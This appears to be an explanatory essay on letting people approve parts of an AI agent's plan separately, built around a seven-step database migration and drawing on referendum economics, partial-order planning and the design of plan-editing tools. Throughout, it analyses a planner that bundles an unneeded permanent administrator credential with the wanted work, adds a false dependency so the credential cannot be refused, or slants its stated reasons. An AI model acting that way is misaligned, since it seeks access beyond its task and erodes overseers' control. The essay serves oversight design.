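# Splitting AI-generated plans into parts that can be approved separately

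## What does it mean to approve part of a plan?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files, calling other services and sometimes spending money. Many agents write a plan first and wait for a person to approve it. The person usually makes one decision about the whole plan. Dividing a plan for approval means writing it so that the person can approve some parts, reject the rest, and still get a result that works.

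The planner is the AI system that drafts the plan. The approver is whoever must consent before the plan, or part of it, goes ahead. This can be one engineer, a committee, or a second AI system that checks the first. A component is the smallest part of the plan that the approver can accept or reject separately. It can be a step, a group of steps, or a resource item, which means money, computing power, a credential or a standing permission that the plan requests. Partial approval means accepting some components and rejecting others. Under take-it-or-leave-it approval, the approver must accept or reject the whole plan.

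Partial approval is rarely simple, because the components of a plan usually depend on each other. One component depends on another when it cannot work, or cannot work safely, without the other. If an approver rejects an early step, several later ones may no longer make sense.

### A database move in seven steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server, and the agent comes back with this plan.

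| Step | What the agent would do | Needs | Value to the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Back up the database | nothing | −1 |
| B | Rent a new server | nothing | −2 |
| C | Copy the data to the new server | A and B | −1 |
| D | Switch traffic to the new server | C | +10 |
| E | Delete the old server | D | +2 |
| F | Give the agent a permanent administrator credential | nothing | −5 |
| G | Upgrade an unrelated reporting tool | nothing | −1 |

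The values are invented. Doing nothing counts as 0, and the values of the steps add up, which isn't always true of real steps. A, B and C have only downsides, so their values are negative. Nearly all the benefit comes at D, when customers start using the new server, and E adds a little because the company stops paying for the old one.

C needs B because the data has to go somewhere. It needs A only for safety, because the copy would still work without a backup, but a failure halfway through could then lose customer records. E needs D because deleting the old server while customers still use it would take the service down.

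No other step needs F or G. The agent needs some access to do the move, but access that expires at the end of the job would be enough. F grants it permanent administrator rights, and the approver assigns that risk a value of −5. G may be a sensible upgrade for another time.

The values in the column add up to 2 for the whole plan and 8 without F and G. Steps A to E together are an approvable set, meaning a set of components that contains everything its members depend on. D has the value +10, but it isn't an approvable set by itself because the new server would have no data.

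### Whole plans, single actions and components

Current products mostly ask users to approve either the whole plan or one action at a time. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent reads a project's code and drafts a plan, and it edits nothing until the user approves. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar agent whose user can either approve the plan or send it back with comments for another draft.

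Users approve single actions while the agent works, by answering prompts that ask whether it may run a command or write to a file. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15. They note that a request as ordinary as reorganising a login module can set off dozens of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was moving users away from manual prompts, and it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users approve prompts without reading them, but it also doesn't show how many of the risky requests they would catch.

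Users can also combine the two forms of consent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), accepting a plan in Claude Code does not give blanket permission for any method. One option on the approval screen starts the work but still has the user review each edit.

A component is usually larger than a single action and smaller than a whole plan. Copying the data, step C, might take forty commands. Someone who approves each action would answer forty prompts about C without being asked whether to copy the data at all. Step F might take only one command, so its prompt would be one among many and would look much like a request to list some files. F is easier to notice in the whole plan, where it is line six of seven, but the approver can't refuse it there without refusing the entire move.

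According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents get their permissions, several tool calls may carry out a single decision that the user has already approved, and a new call within the scope of that decision needs no new approval. Any expansion of access should be requested separately. Under this rule, approving C once covers all forty commands, but F needs its own approval.

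### Why a take-it-or-leave-it plan favours its author

If the approver can only accept or reject all seven steps together, she accepts, because the full plan is worth 2 to her and rejecting it is worth 0. She would do so even if she had read every line, valued F correctly and disliked it. The move itself is worth 8 to her, so the planner could have added unwanted extras that lowered the plan's value by nearly 8 points before she refused.

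Political economists worked this out before AI agents existed. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums in which an official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no money at all. Voters accept any budget they consider at least as good as the fallback. An official who wants the largest possible budget therefore proposes the largest one a majority will accept, which can be far more than most voters want.

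In a simplified version with one voter, a town can replace its old bridge but must demolish it to build the new one. Suppose spending E million on the new bridge is worth 10E − E² to the voter, which peaks at 25 when E = 5. If the old bridge is useless, worth 0, the voter will accept any budget up to 10 million. At 10 million the new bridge is also worth 0, and Romer and Rosenthal count a tie as a yes. The official asks for 10 million, and the voter pays twice the ideal amount for a bridge that leaves them no better off than before. If the old bridge is worth 16, the highest budget that passes is 8 million, and if it is worth 21, the highest is 7 million.

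A bad fallback therefore helps whoever writes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal show that this also holds with many voters, as long as the fallback gets worse for everyone or falls further short of what the median voter wants. In Oregon, school boards could spend up to a legal limit tied to the district's 1916 budget, and needed a vote to go above it. Romer and Rosenthal predict that districts with a tiny 1916 base should end up with larger school budgets, other things equal, because a no vote there would leave the schools with almost nothing. Their 1978 paper presents no data to test this prediction.

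The same thing happens in the database example. If the old server is failing and doing nothing is worth −6 instead of 0, the clean move is still worth 8, so the room for extras grows from 8 points to 14. In the referendums, the law sets the fallback and the official can't change it. But a planner often tells the approver how bad things will get if she refuses, and she may have no other source.

All of this can happen with a well-meaning planner. Romer and Rosenthal assume an official who sincerely believes in the service and wants more of it. An agent that asks for a permanent credential to make the next job easier fits that description well enough. Bundling means offering a wanted and an unwanted item only together. Putting F and G in the same take-it-or-leave-it package as the move is bundling, and it works here without the agent falsely claiming that the move needs F.

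The town-hall model assumes a single vote, a proposer who knows what the voters want, and no rival proposals. The last two assumptions fit AI agents less well. A planner won't know exactly what the approver values, so one that wanted extras approved would have to leave a margin for error. Rival plans are also easier to get than rival proposals were in Oregon. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) quote a developer who has two models write plans for the same job and then lets each adopt the other's good ideas. If only one of the two plans includes F, that is evidence about whether the job needs F.

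The biggest difference is that users can usually send a plan back. Suppose that the approver loses 1 point by reading another draft, and that the planner removes whatever she objects to. She will then send back any plan whose extras lose her more than 1 point. A planner that expects this drops F and keeps G, which loses her exactly 1 point. The limit on her loss from extras has fallen from 8 points to the loss from reading one more draft, and the state of the old server no longer matters much.

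That is a large improvement, but it depends on her spotting F and on the new draft changing nothing else. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, some of whom said they reread all of an agent's code after each fix because the agent might have changed other places. She would have the same reason to reread a redrafted plan. Striking out F and leaving the other lines unchanged takes less work, which is the practical case for partial approval even where revision is available.

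Extra rounds can help the proposer when a group votes by majority. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a setter who makes several proposals in a row to such a group, adjusting each one to whatever passed last. With enough rounds, and under a condition on preferences that holds in many rich policy problems, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point. The result requires that majority preferences can run in a circle, so that a series of changes, each preferred by a majority to the one before, can end somewhere most members like less than the starting point. A single approver with consistent preferences accepts a change only if it leaves her better off than the last one, so extra rounds win the planner nothing that its first offer couldn't have won. A committee that approves an agent's plans by majority vote has less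 protection than a single approver.

A veto protects the approver from anything worse than doing nothing, but it doesn't get her from 2 to 8. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, separating the authority to act from the authority to decide which options anyone sees. An agent that decides which options people see can leave out admissible ones, rank the others, or word the reasons for them, and so steer the outcome even when somebody downstream can block it. The five-step version of the database move was feasible all along, but the approver never saw it as a choice.

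### Before, during and after the agent runs

Approving part of a plan only makes sense when people are looking, and recent studies of software developers, who use agents more heavily than most, give some idea of when that is. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers oversee agents at every stage. Before the agent runs, developers set limits on it and draft the plan with it. During the run they may watch its log, though most of those interviewed rarely did. Afterwards they review the result, and they talked about this work most. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest is a likely reason they rarely watched.

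Park and colleagues observed 19 developers at work and then read 102 Reddit threads. The developers repeatedly revised a plan until they were satisfied, gave it to the agent, and then often just waited. In 30 of the threads, the researchers marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. People who post at length about their agents may not be typical, but this ranking matches the interviews.

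A larger survey suggests that developers do more in the middle stage. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% of the 203 developers surveyed said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. About half (51%) gave the agent changing more than they asked for as a reason for stepping in, which is a fair description of step G. Developers were least likely to give the agent a lot of independence in planning (34%, compared with 53% in testing). But differences between individual developers explained far more of the variation than differences between activities did, so this gap is less reliable than it looks.

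The survey's results are least encouraging for single actions. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant. These figures are self-reported by volunteers, who may well overstate how carefully they review, in which case the true percentages are higher.

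For the database move, review afterwards comes too late for E, because the old server is gone, and late for F, because the agent has already held the credential for a while. Prompts during the run would catch F only if the approver is still reading them by then. Developers already spend effort on the draft plan, and refusing a component is easiest at that stage. But several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent then did, and judged the finished work by how good the plan had looked. An approver who strikes out F and then checks only the plan will not find out if the agent creates the credential anyway.

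## When can a step be removed without breaking the rest?

The person approving the database move can remove F, the permanent credential, because no other step uses it. If she removes B, the new server, the agent has nowhere to copy the data, so C, D and E have to be removed too. Before she removes a step, she needs to know which others will stop working, and that is determined by how the steps depend on one another.

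### Four ties between steps

One step may supply what another needs. B supplies the server that C copies to, and C supplies the data that customers will use after D. The dependence goes one way, so she can't reject B and keep C. She can reject C and keep B, although she would be renting an empty server. The copy (C) depends on the backup (A) in the same way, because the planner has made a backup a condition of starting the copy.

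Two steps may use the same limited resource. Suppose the backup and the reporting-tool upgrade (G) both need space on a disk that has room for only one of them. Neither step needs the other, and rejecting one leaves room for the other. But she could approve both, perhaps on different days, and then find that they can't both go ahead.

Stopping between two steps may leave the system in a bad state. Customers keep placing orders while the agent copies the data, so the old and new databases no longer match. One way to prevent this is to freeze the old database until customers have moved to the new one. With the freeze, if the approver accepts C (copying the data) but rejects D (moving customers), nobody can place an order. D needs C for the data, and C needs D to end the freeze. The planner should write steps that need each other as one component. Without the freeze, stopping after C is safe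 but useless, because the approver has paid for a server that no customer uses.

A step can also undo something another step relies on. For example, step C reads from the old server, and step E deletes that server. The planner can usually avoid such a conflict by running the steps in the right order, which here means running C first. Rejecting either step also removes the conflict, so it restricts the order of the two steps but doesn't stop the reviewer from rejecting one of them.

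### Preconditions, causal links and threats

Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, have precise definitions for supplying and undoing. *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* (Olz and Bercher, 2019) gives the usual ones. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, as well as a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. C's preconditions might be that the new server exists, the old server holds the data and there is a backup. C makes it true that the new server holds the data. A sequence of actions solves a task if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

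A simple planner stores its plan as a list, so every step has a fixed place. A partial-order planner orders two steps only when it has a reason to, and it records the reason. *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblatt, 1991) presented a short algorithm of this kind that never examines the same partial plan twice. Smith and Peot (1993) wrote that much of the recent work in planning built on this algorithm.

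The planner works backwards from the goal. It picks a fact that some step needs and that nothing supplies yet. It chooses a step that makes the fact true, either one already in the plan or a new one, and places it before the step that needs the fact. Then it records a causal link, which consists of the supplying step, the fact and the step that uses it. If the supplying step is new, the planner adds that step's preconditions to the facts still to be supplied. It stops when none are left.

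The goal of the database move is for customers to use the new server. D makes that true, but it needs the data to be on the new server, so the plan includes C. C needs the server from B and the backup from A, so the plan includes those steps too. The plan leaves out F and G because no step needs a fact that either of them makes true. It includes E only if the goal is also to get rid of the old server.

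A threat is a step that makes a linked fact false and could run between the step that supplies the fact and the step that uses it. According to *Partial-Order Planning*, a textbook account, a threat must be moved before the supplier or after the step that uses the fact. C needs the old server to hold the data, which is true from the start, and E makes that false. Nothing can run before the start, so E must run after C has finished.

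### What a numbered list hides

Smith and Peot use the example of a small machine shop that has to shape two parts and fasten them together. Bolting needs a drilled hole in each part, and shaping a part ruins any hole already in it, so the planner puts shaping before drilling and drilling before bolting. The two orderings look the same in a list, but shaping comes first only because it is a threat to the holes. If someone strikes out the shaping, the agent can still drill and bolt the unshaped parts. If someone strikes out the drilling, the bolting fails.

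Other orderings exist only because the plan is written as a list. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 1998) gives the example of a toy-car assembly line where fitting the wheels takes five steps: move the wheels to the workstation, pressurise an air container, inflate the tyres, move the chassis over, and mount the wheels. A list puts all ten pairs of steps in order, but only six of those orderings matter. For instance, the chassis can arrive at any time before the wheels are mounted.

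The full car takes nine steps and 29 units of time in the order given. If the planner drops the unnecessary orderings and runs steps side by side where it can, the time falls to 25. It falls to 16 if the planner also fits the top before the wheels. The chassis can't be at two workstations at once, so one job had to come first, and the original plan put the wheels first. Bäckström points out that a planner usually knows too little to choose well between the two orders and picks one arbitrarily. A person reading the finished list could easily conclude that the wheels must be fitted before the top.

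Listing the database move's steps from A to G orders all 21 pairs of steps, but only nine of those orderings matter. A and B can swap places, and F and G can go anywhere, so the agent could run the seven steps in 84 orders without breaking anything.

According to *Least Commitment Planning*, a blog post from April 2026, most agent planners write an ordered list of steps, though the post cites no survey. It recommends recording which steps use each step's output, so that when a step fails, the agent repairs only the steps that relied on it. The same record would show an approver which other steps she would lose by rejecting one.

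### Testing a removal

The simplest test is to take the step out and check whether the rest still works. This is quick in a plan with a fixed order, because a program can check each remaining step's preconditions in one pass. Olz and Bercher show that the test becomes much harder if the remaining steps can be reordered.

In an example from Olz and Bercher, a plan has four steps that the goal requires and a fifth that supplies facts to the third and fourth. Without the fifth step, the other four fail in the order one, two, three, four. They work in the order one, two, four, three, because the fourth step also supplies what the third needs. Someone who checked only the first order would keep an unnecessary step. Olz and Bercher prove that deciding whether a plan can still work in some new order after one step is removed is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in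 every case. The practical uses they had in mind include planning software that lets a person ask for changes. One such system, MAPGEN, served the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

This result hardly matters for a plan like the database move, because seven steps have only 5,040 possible orders and a computer can try them all. Olz and Bercher also show that the difficulty comes from later steps that could provide what the removed step provided. The check is fast when there are no such steps. Nothing after B can supply a server, so the move clearly can't go ahead if B is rejected.

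In practice, the lists of preconditions and effects are often missing or incomplete. An agent that writes "upgrade the reporting tool" may not mention that the upgrade restarts the machine running the copy. G would then pass the test for independence from C, but running the two together would fail.

The test also depends on the goal. Planning researchers call part of a plan redundant if removing it leaves the plan valid. A plan with no redundant part is "perfectly justified", a term that *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) traces to Fink and Yang (1992). If the goal is only that customers use the new server, F and G are redundant, as the approver would hope, but so is E, which she wants. The backup, A, is also redundant unless someone has listed it as a precondition of C, so a program given only the goal would remove it.

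Some steps can be removed only as a group. Suppose a plan pauses customer logins and later resumes them, and nothing in between needs the pause. Removing only the second step locks customers out, while removing both does no harm. An approver who tests one step at a time would keep both. According to Olz and Bercher, Fink and Yang proved that deciding whether a plan contains any removable group is NP-complete, even when the order of the steps is fixed.

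### Counting the approvable sets

A set of steps is approvable if it contains everything its members depend on. A, B and C can therefore be approved together, but C and D can't be approved without A and B. The empty set is also approvable, and choosing it means rejecting the whole plan.

In the database move there are seven approvable sets among the first five steps: nothing, A alone, B alone, A and B, A to C, A to D, and A to E. Since F and G are independent of the other steps, the approver can add F, G, both or neither to any of the seven, which gives 7 × 4 = 28 approvable sets.

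| What the approver may choose | Number of choices | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan or nothing | 2 | 2 |
| A point at which to stop, in the order A to G | 8 | 8 |
| Any approvable set | 28 | 8 |
| Any steps at all | 128 | 12, on paper |

The 12 in the last row comes from taking only steps D and E. The agent would then send customers to a server with no data and delete the old server. Of the 128 possible choices of steps, 100 leave out something that a chosen step needs.

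Choosing where to stop the plan looks as good as choosing freely among the 28 sets, but only because the planner listed F and G last. The right to halt an agent protects the approver only from extras that come after the useful part. If F came first, she would have to accept it to reach the move, and her best stopping point would be worth 3 instead of 8. The planner could use that order without telling her anything false, since F can run at any time.

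An approvable set will run, but it may not be worth running. For example, A and B together give her a backup and an empty server, which is worth −3 to her. Only seven of the 28 sets are worth more than doing nothing, and all seven contain A to D. She can compare all 28 herself, and for longer plans, algorithms can find the best set without listing every one. Adding up values this way assumes that each step's value to her doesn't depend on which others she takes.

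If two people each choose an approvable set, the steps they both accepted also form an approvable set, and so do the steps that at least one of them accepted. Each person's set includes everything its steps need, so a step that both chose has its needs in both sets, and a step that either chose has its needs in the combined set. For example, if an engineer approves A to D plus G and the finance team approves A to E, they agree on A to D, and the agent can carry out those four steps.

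This fails if steps compete for a limited resource. If the disk has room for the backup or the upgrade but not both, one person can approve A and another G, and the two steps won't fit together. Ten of the 28 sets contain both A and G, so only 18 would remain. The planner has to state such limits separately, because a list of what each step needs won't show them.

### What one more dependency does

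The table below gives the effect of rejecting each step while keeping everything else that can still run.

| Step rejected | Steps lost with it | Value of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, D, E | −8 |
| B | C, D, E | −7 |
| C | D, E | −9 |
| D | E | −10 |
| E | none | 0 |
| F | none | 7 |
| G | none | 3 |

Suppose the planner adds one line to the plan that makes C depend on F, the permanent credential. Rejecting F then also removes C, D and E, and the remaining plan is worth −4 instead of 7, so she would do better to reject everything.

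The number of approvable sets falls from 28 to 22. Without C, the approver can approve any combination of A, B and F, which makes eight sets. If she approves C, she must also approve A, B and F, and can stop after C, D or E, which makes three more. She can add G to any of these eleven sets or leave it out, so there are 22. The six missing sets are those that include the data copy but leave out the credential.

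She has lost about a fifth of her choices, but the value of her best choice has fallen from 8 to 3, and only three sets are now worth more than doing nothing, down from seven. The number of choices is therefore a poor measure of her freedom. A planner could double it by adding any independent step, even a trivial one, just as adding G raised the count from 14 to 28. Her best option, A to F, is still worth more than refusing everything, so she approves the credential.

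### Dependencies of fact and of design

Whether F belongs in the plan now depends on whether C really needs it. Every method of copying needs some access to both servers, but temporary access would do. A dependency of fact holds for every method of doing the task, while a dependency of design exists only because the planner chose a method that needs it over an available one that doesn't.

In the machine shop example, bolting two parts together requires drilled holes in any plan, but the parts could be glued instead, without holes. Smith and Peot represent such alternatives in a graph of every action that could help reach the goal. An action in the graph needs all of its preconditions, while each precondition needs only one of the actions that could supply it. A finished plan contains only one route through the graph. Someone who objects to the drilling in "drill, drill, bolt" will learn from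 the plan that the bolting depends on it, but not that glue would make both unnecessary.

A dependency of fact is fairly easy to check, at least where the steps list their preconditions. The approver, or a program, removes B and sees that C has nowhere to write. The same test can mislead her about F. If the planner wrote C to log in with the permanent credential, the copy fails without F, so the test shows a dependency that comes only from the planner's choice of credential.

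Asking why F is there won't help much either. Planning software can explain a step by following the causal links from it to the goal. F had no such links before the planner added the line. Now F gives the access that C needs, C supplies the data that D needs, and D moves the customers. Olz and Bercher warn that these explanations are of doubtful use for a redundant step, but F is no longer redundant in the plan as written. C's need for F is still a false dependency, meaning that the plan states it but the task doesn't require it. A planner could create one deliberately or by reusing a method that worked last time.

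The plan alone doesn't show an approver whether a dependency between steps is necessary or results from the planner's choice of method. One working method without the dependency shows that it isn't necessary, but if nobody offers one, she can't tell whether none exists or nobody looked. The planner is better able to generate alternatives than she is, but its plan contains only one method. A second model's plan may contain another, but if both plans require permanent rights, she learns little, because the two models may share the same tendency.

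A dependency of design may still be a good choice, because the alternative may be worse. Gluing may be weaker than bolting. A temporary credential may expire in the middle of a long copy, or the company may have no system that issues one. The reviewer therefore has to compare two ways of doing the job, including one that nobody has planned in detail, whereas for a dependency of fact she only has to check one.

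Whether a dependency is a fact or the planner's choice also depends on how someone describes the task. Copying the data requires a destination, but step B is to rent a server, and renting was the planner's choice if the company has a spare machine. If the approver questioned every such choice, she would end up redesigning the whole plan. It makes more sense to ask for an alternative only where a dependency forces her to accept something she would otherwise refuse, which in this plan is F. If the planner answers that temporary credentials last 12 hours and the copy takes 20, she can ask whether the agent could renew the credential halfway through.

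## How can a plan state what depends on what?

The approver of the database move could ask about renewing a temporary credential because she knew what the credential was for. She could not have learned that from a line reading "create an administrator credential." To give approvers this information, the planner can write a short record for each component of what it does, what it needs and why.

Some agents already write part of such a record. Li, Wu and Tan (2025), in *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, wanted phone assistants to reuse old plans because writing a new one took about 32 seconds on average. They prompt the model to list which steps each step depends on, then store each step with its description, inputs, outputs, dependencies and the software container it runs in. In their example, a traveller wants a ticket from Hefei to Beijing. Step 5, which compares flight and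 train prices, depends on steps 3 and 4, which look up those prices.

A program needs little more than this to run the steps in a workable order, but an approver also needs to know the reasons, the alternatives and the consequences of refusing. A fuller record for C and F might look like this.

| Entry | C: copy the data | F: permanent administrator credential |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Put the customer data on the new server so that customers can use it | Let the agent log in for future jobs without asking again |
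| Actions | Copy every table, then copy new orders as they arrive until customers have moved | Create an administrator account with no expiry date |
| Inputs | The old database, the new server's address, a finished backup | None |
| Outputs | A complete copy on the new server | A login for the agent |
| Resource items | Access to both servers for about 20 hours | Permanent administrator rights |
| Needs | B, because the data has to go somewhere; A, because a failed copy could lose records | Nothing |
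| Alternatives | Load the backup onto the new server instead of copying the live database | A temporary credential, renewed once during the copy |
| Lost if rejected | D and E; customers stay on the old server | Nothing in this plan; the agent must ask again next time |
| How to undo it | Delete the copy | Delete the account, which doesn't reverse anything the agent did with it |

An alternative can have its own dependencies. If the agent loads the backup instead of copying the live database, C can't run without A, which it previously needed only for safety.

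The planner shouldn't fill in every entry itself. Software can work out what the approver loses by rejecting a component, since that follows from the dependencies. It can also check that every input is either an output of another component or something the company already has. The purpose, the reasons and the alternatives are harder to check, and the planner could slant them to get a component approved.

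Seven records of this size contain more than sixty entries, and few people will read that many for an ordinary job. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool for Excel whose agent may write at most seven steps, with one sentence per step and no technical detail. A planner could show the approver a similarly short list and let her open the full record behind any line she doubts.

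### Needing, helping, and needing one of two

If the approver rejects either A or B, C should stop. C doesn't need F, which only helps by saving the agent from renewing a temporary credential once during the copy. If the planner can only write "C depends on F", a small convenience becomes a requirement, and rejecting F stops the whole move. The record should therefore list what a component needs separately from what helps it, and include how much it helps. The approver can then compare one saved renewal with the 5 points she would spend on F.

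A list of needs can also mislead when any one of several things would be enough. Suppose the traveller refuses to fly and strikes out the flight search, step 3. The price comparison needs steps 3 and 4, so it must be removed too, along with the recommendation in step 7, which needs the comparison. The traveller is left with a date, a weather forecast, a list of trains and a calendar check, even though the assistant could easily have recommended a train from the train prices alone.

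The planner can prevent this by writing "needs all of" or "needs one of" in front of each list. For the copy, the entry would read "needs all of A and B, and one of F or a temporary credential." The approver can then reject F without losing C.

### What happens when the approver strikes something out

If other components need the one she rejects, either the software deletes them too or the planner has to find a substitute.

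fal, a platform for running AI models, deletes them. According to its documentation, its agent shows a plan as a list of steps that the user can rename, reorder, add to or remove, and removing a step also removes the steps that depend on it. The user can also put a checkpoint on any step, which the agent can't pass without approval.

If the approver struck out B under this rule, C, D and E would disappear with it, and she would see immediately that the move depends on the new server. But the plan would still contain A, F and G, which together are worth −7 to her. A, the backup, was only there to protect the copy, and a program that only looks for steps that can no longer run won't detect that A is no longer needed. If the plan recorded the purpose of each component, the program could prompt her to decide whether to keep A.

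Deleting the steps that depend on B makes sense, since nothing else in the plan can supply a server. Deleting C makes less sense if the planner has written it to log in with F, because a small change to C would let the move go ahead. She needs a redraft, and the tool can make that easier to request. In Obvious' *Plans & Approval Workflows* (2026), a help page for an agent product, the user attaches notes to individual steps and the software sends them to the agent as one message. According to the page, the agent revises only the steps with notes. She could write "use a temporary credential" on F and "log in with that" on C, and get both changes in one new draft.

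Obvious also lists sensitive actions, such as sending messages, separately from the steps. The user can allow each action, ask to review it when it comes up, or block it, in which case the agent skips it. This is close to approving resource items separately. She could block F and approve everything else, but the copy would fail if it still relied on F.

The Excel tool lets users add, remove, reorder and rewrite steps, and run the plan only up to a chosen step. If a planner had listed F first, the approver could move it to the end and run only the steps before it.

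Kumar and colleagues tested the tool on 24 people, each of whom also used a version without planning. Participants made fewer corrections afterwards with the planning tool and liked it better, but the finished workbooks were about equally good. The tasks were open-ended and harmless, so we can't tell from the study whether editing a plan catches something like F.

In early trials, Kumar and colleagues gave one agent instructions for both planning and execution, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning or edit the plan while executing. They fixed this by using separate agents for planning and execution. The executing agent can read the plan and mark steps as done, but it can't change them. An approver who has struck out F has good reason to want the same arrangement.

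A user's edits also have to change the plan the agent follows. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which the user edits the plan directly and must accept it before anything runs. The plan on the screen is in a different form from the agent's own, so the software has to translate each edit, and a translation error could leave a rejected step in the agent's plan.

When the planner offers a substitute, the approver has to judge it too. *Plover* (2026), a system for agents that operate graphical programs, keeps proposed revisions separate from the current plan so that users can look at a repair before they accept it. The approver could then compare a new C with the old one before replacing it.

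### Editing the graph directly

At least in a small plan, a graph with a box for each step and an arrow for each dependency makes it easy to see dependencies that a numbered list doesn't show. The arrows must not form a cycle, because then no step in the cycle could start.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a system in which people edit such a graph. They can add or delete steps and arrows by hand, and the software applies these edits exactly, without using the language model. They can merge two steps or split one, with or without the model's help. They can also comment on the whole plan or a selected part and have the model redraft it.

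He and colleagues gave 13 people from an industrial research lab plans with errors and asked them to repair the plans and get the right answer. Participants saw editing by hand as precise but laborious, and commenting on the whole plan as easy but risky. Ten liked to clean up a plan before running any of it. The new features (comments on a selected part, merging and splitting) did not lead to better plans than the basic ones, which did slightly better. Later in the sessions, which lasted up to nearly three hours, tired participants began to accept plausible results without checking them.

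Merging two steps into one box is right when the steps need each other. But if someone merged C with F, the approver could no longer reject F by itself.

He and colleagues also measured how well models redraft plans. They made 1,150 faulty plans by breaking 200 correct ones in known ways, then told a model in plain words how to reverse the damage. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left between 97% and 100% of the other steps unchanged. When it rewrote only the selected part, the other steps stayed the same by design, but the repaired plan often didn't work. On the arithmetic problems, 84% of the fully rewritten plans gave the right answer, compared with 55% when the model saw and rewrote only the selected part. Showing it the rest of the plan raised the 55% to 66%. The worst case was merging steps that run side by side, where a full rewrite scored 76% and rewriting only the selected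 part scored 2%.

So if the approver asks for a substitute for F and protects everything else, she may get a plan that doesn't fit together. If she lets the planner rewrite everything, she will probably get one that works, but with an occasional change to a step she has already approved. It seems better to allow the full rewrite and have ordinary software compare the two versions, so that she reviews only the components whose record has changed. These were small plans with known errors, and a planner that aimed to keep F could hide a change in a longer one, but a field-by-field comparison checks every field however long the plan is.

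Plans also change after approval. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a system in which a manager model breaks a task into a graph of subtasks and gives each one to a worker agent as soon as the subtasks it depends on are done. After each result, the manager may add, remove, rewrite or cancel subtasks, as long as the graph stays valid. On 36 desktop tasks, the system solved 28% when the manager had to keep its first graph and 58% when it could make up to ten edits. The difference is large, though the workers ran on a very small model, which may need such edits more than most models do.

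An approver who forbade any change to the graph would give up much of that gain, but one who approved the first graph and let the manager edit it freely could end up with F after all. If components have names and records, the approver can let the agent rearrange the steps within an approved component but require it to ask again before it adds a component, a resource item or a new dependency on one.

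Software can check the graph for some errors. In an example from *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a plan makes a poster and a chart and then passes each to the tool meant for the other, though every line reads well by itself. Hao and colleagues trained a small neural network on correct plan graphs to which they had deliberately added errors, and it estimates which steps and arrows are likely to be wrong. When a language model repaired plans with the network's help, whole-plan accuracy was about 16% higher, in relative terms, than with the best competing method.

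They introduced errors into the plans in two ways, by choosing a wrong tool and by omitting or merging steps that the task needs. Neither way adds an unnecessary dependency. The network also scores an arrow higher when the output of one step fits the input of the next, and a login created by F would fit a copy that needs a login. A checker of this kind might well notice that the planner had forgotten the new server, but it isn't trained to spot a credential that the copy could do without.

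### Finding the most valuable approvable set

Given a dependency graph and a value for each component, a computer can find the best set to approve without listing every approvable set. The method comes from operations research, where a classic use is deciding which blocks are worth digging out of an open-pit mine, given that reaching a block of ore requires removing the blocks above it.

*Maximal Closure of a Graph and Applications to Combinatorial Problems* (Picard, 1976) defines a closure as a set of nodes in a graph that also contains every node its members point to. If each node is a component of a plan and points to the components it needs, the closures are exactly the sets of components that can be approved without the rest of the plan. If each component also has a value, the maximal closure is the one with the highest total value.

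*Simple Validation of Maximum Closure of a Graph* (Picard and Queyranne, 1975) gives a short proof that this is the same as finding which pipes to cut in a network, with the least total capacity, so that nothing can flow from its source to its sink. A pipe runs from the source to each component with a positive value, with capacity equal to that value. A pipe runs from each component with a negative value to the sink, with capacity equal to the size of the loss. Each dependency becomes a pipe of unlimited capacity from a component to whatever it needs.

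A cut divides the components into those on the source's side, which she approves, and those on the sink's side, which she rejects. The capacity of the cut is the total capacity of the pipes that run from the approved side to the rejected side. If she approved D and rejected C, the unlimited pipe from D to C would make that total infinite. Cuts with a finite capacity therefore match the approvable sets one for one.

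Two kinds of pipe can cross a finite cut. Pipes from the source to components she has rejected represent gains she gives up, and pipes from components she has approved to the sink represent losses she accepts. The value of her choice is the total possible gains minus the capacity of the cut, so the cut with the smallest capacity gives the best choice.

In the database move the gains are 10 for D and 2 for E, which makes 12.

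| What she approves | Gains given up | Losses accepted | Cut | Value (12 − cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A to D | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| A to E | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A to E and G | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Everything | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

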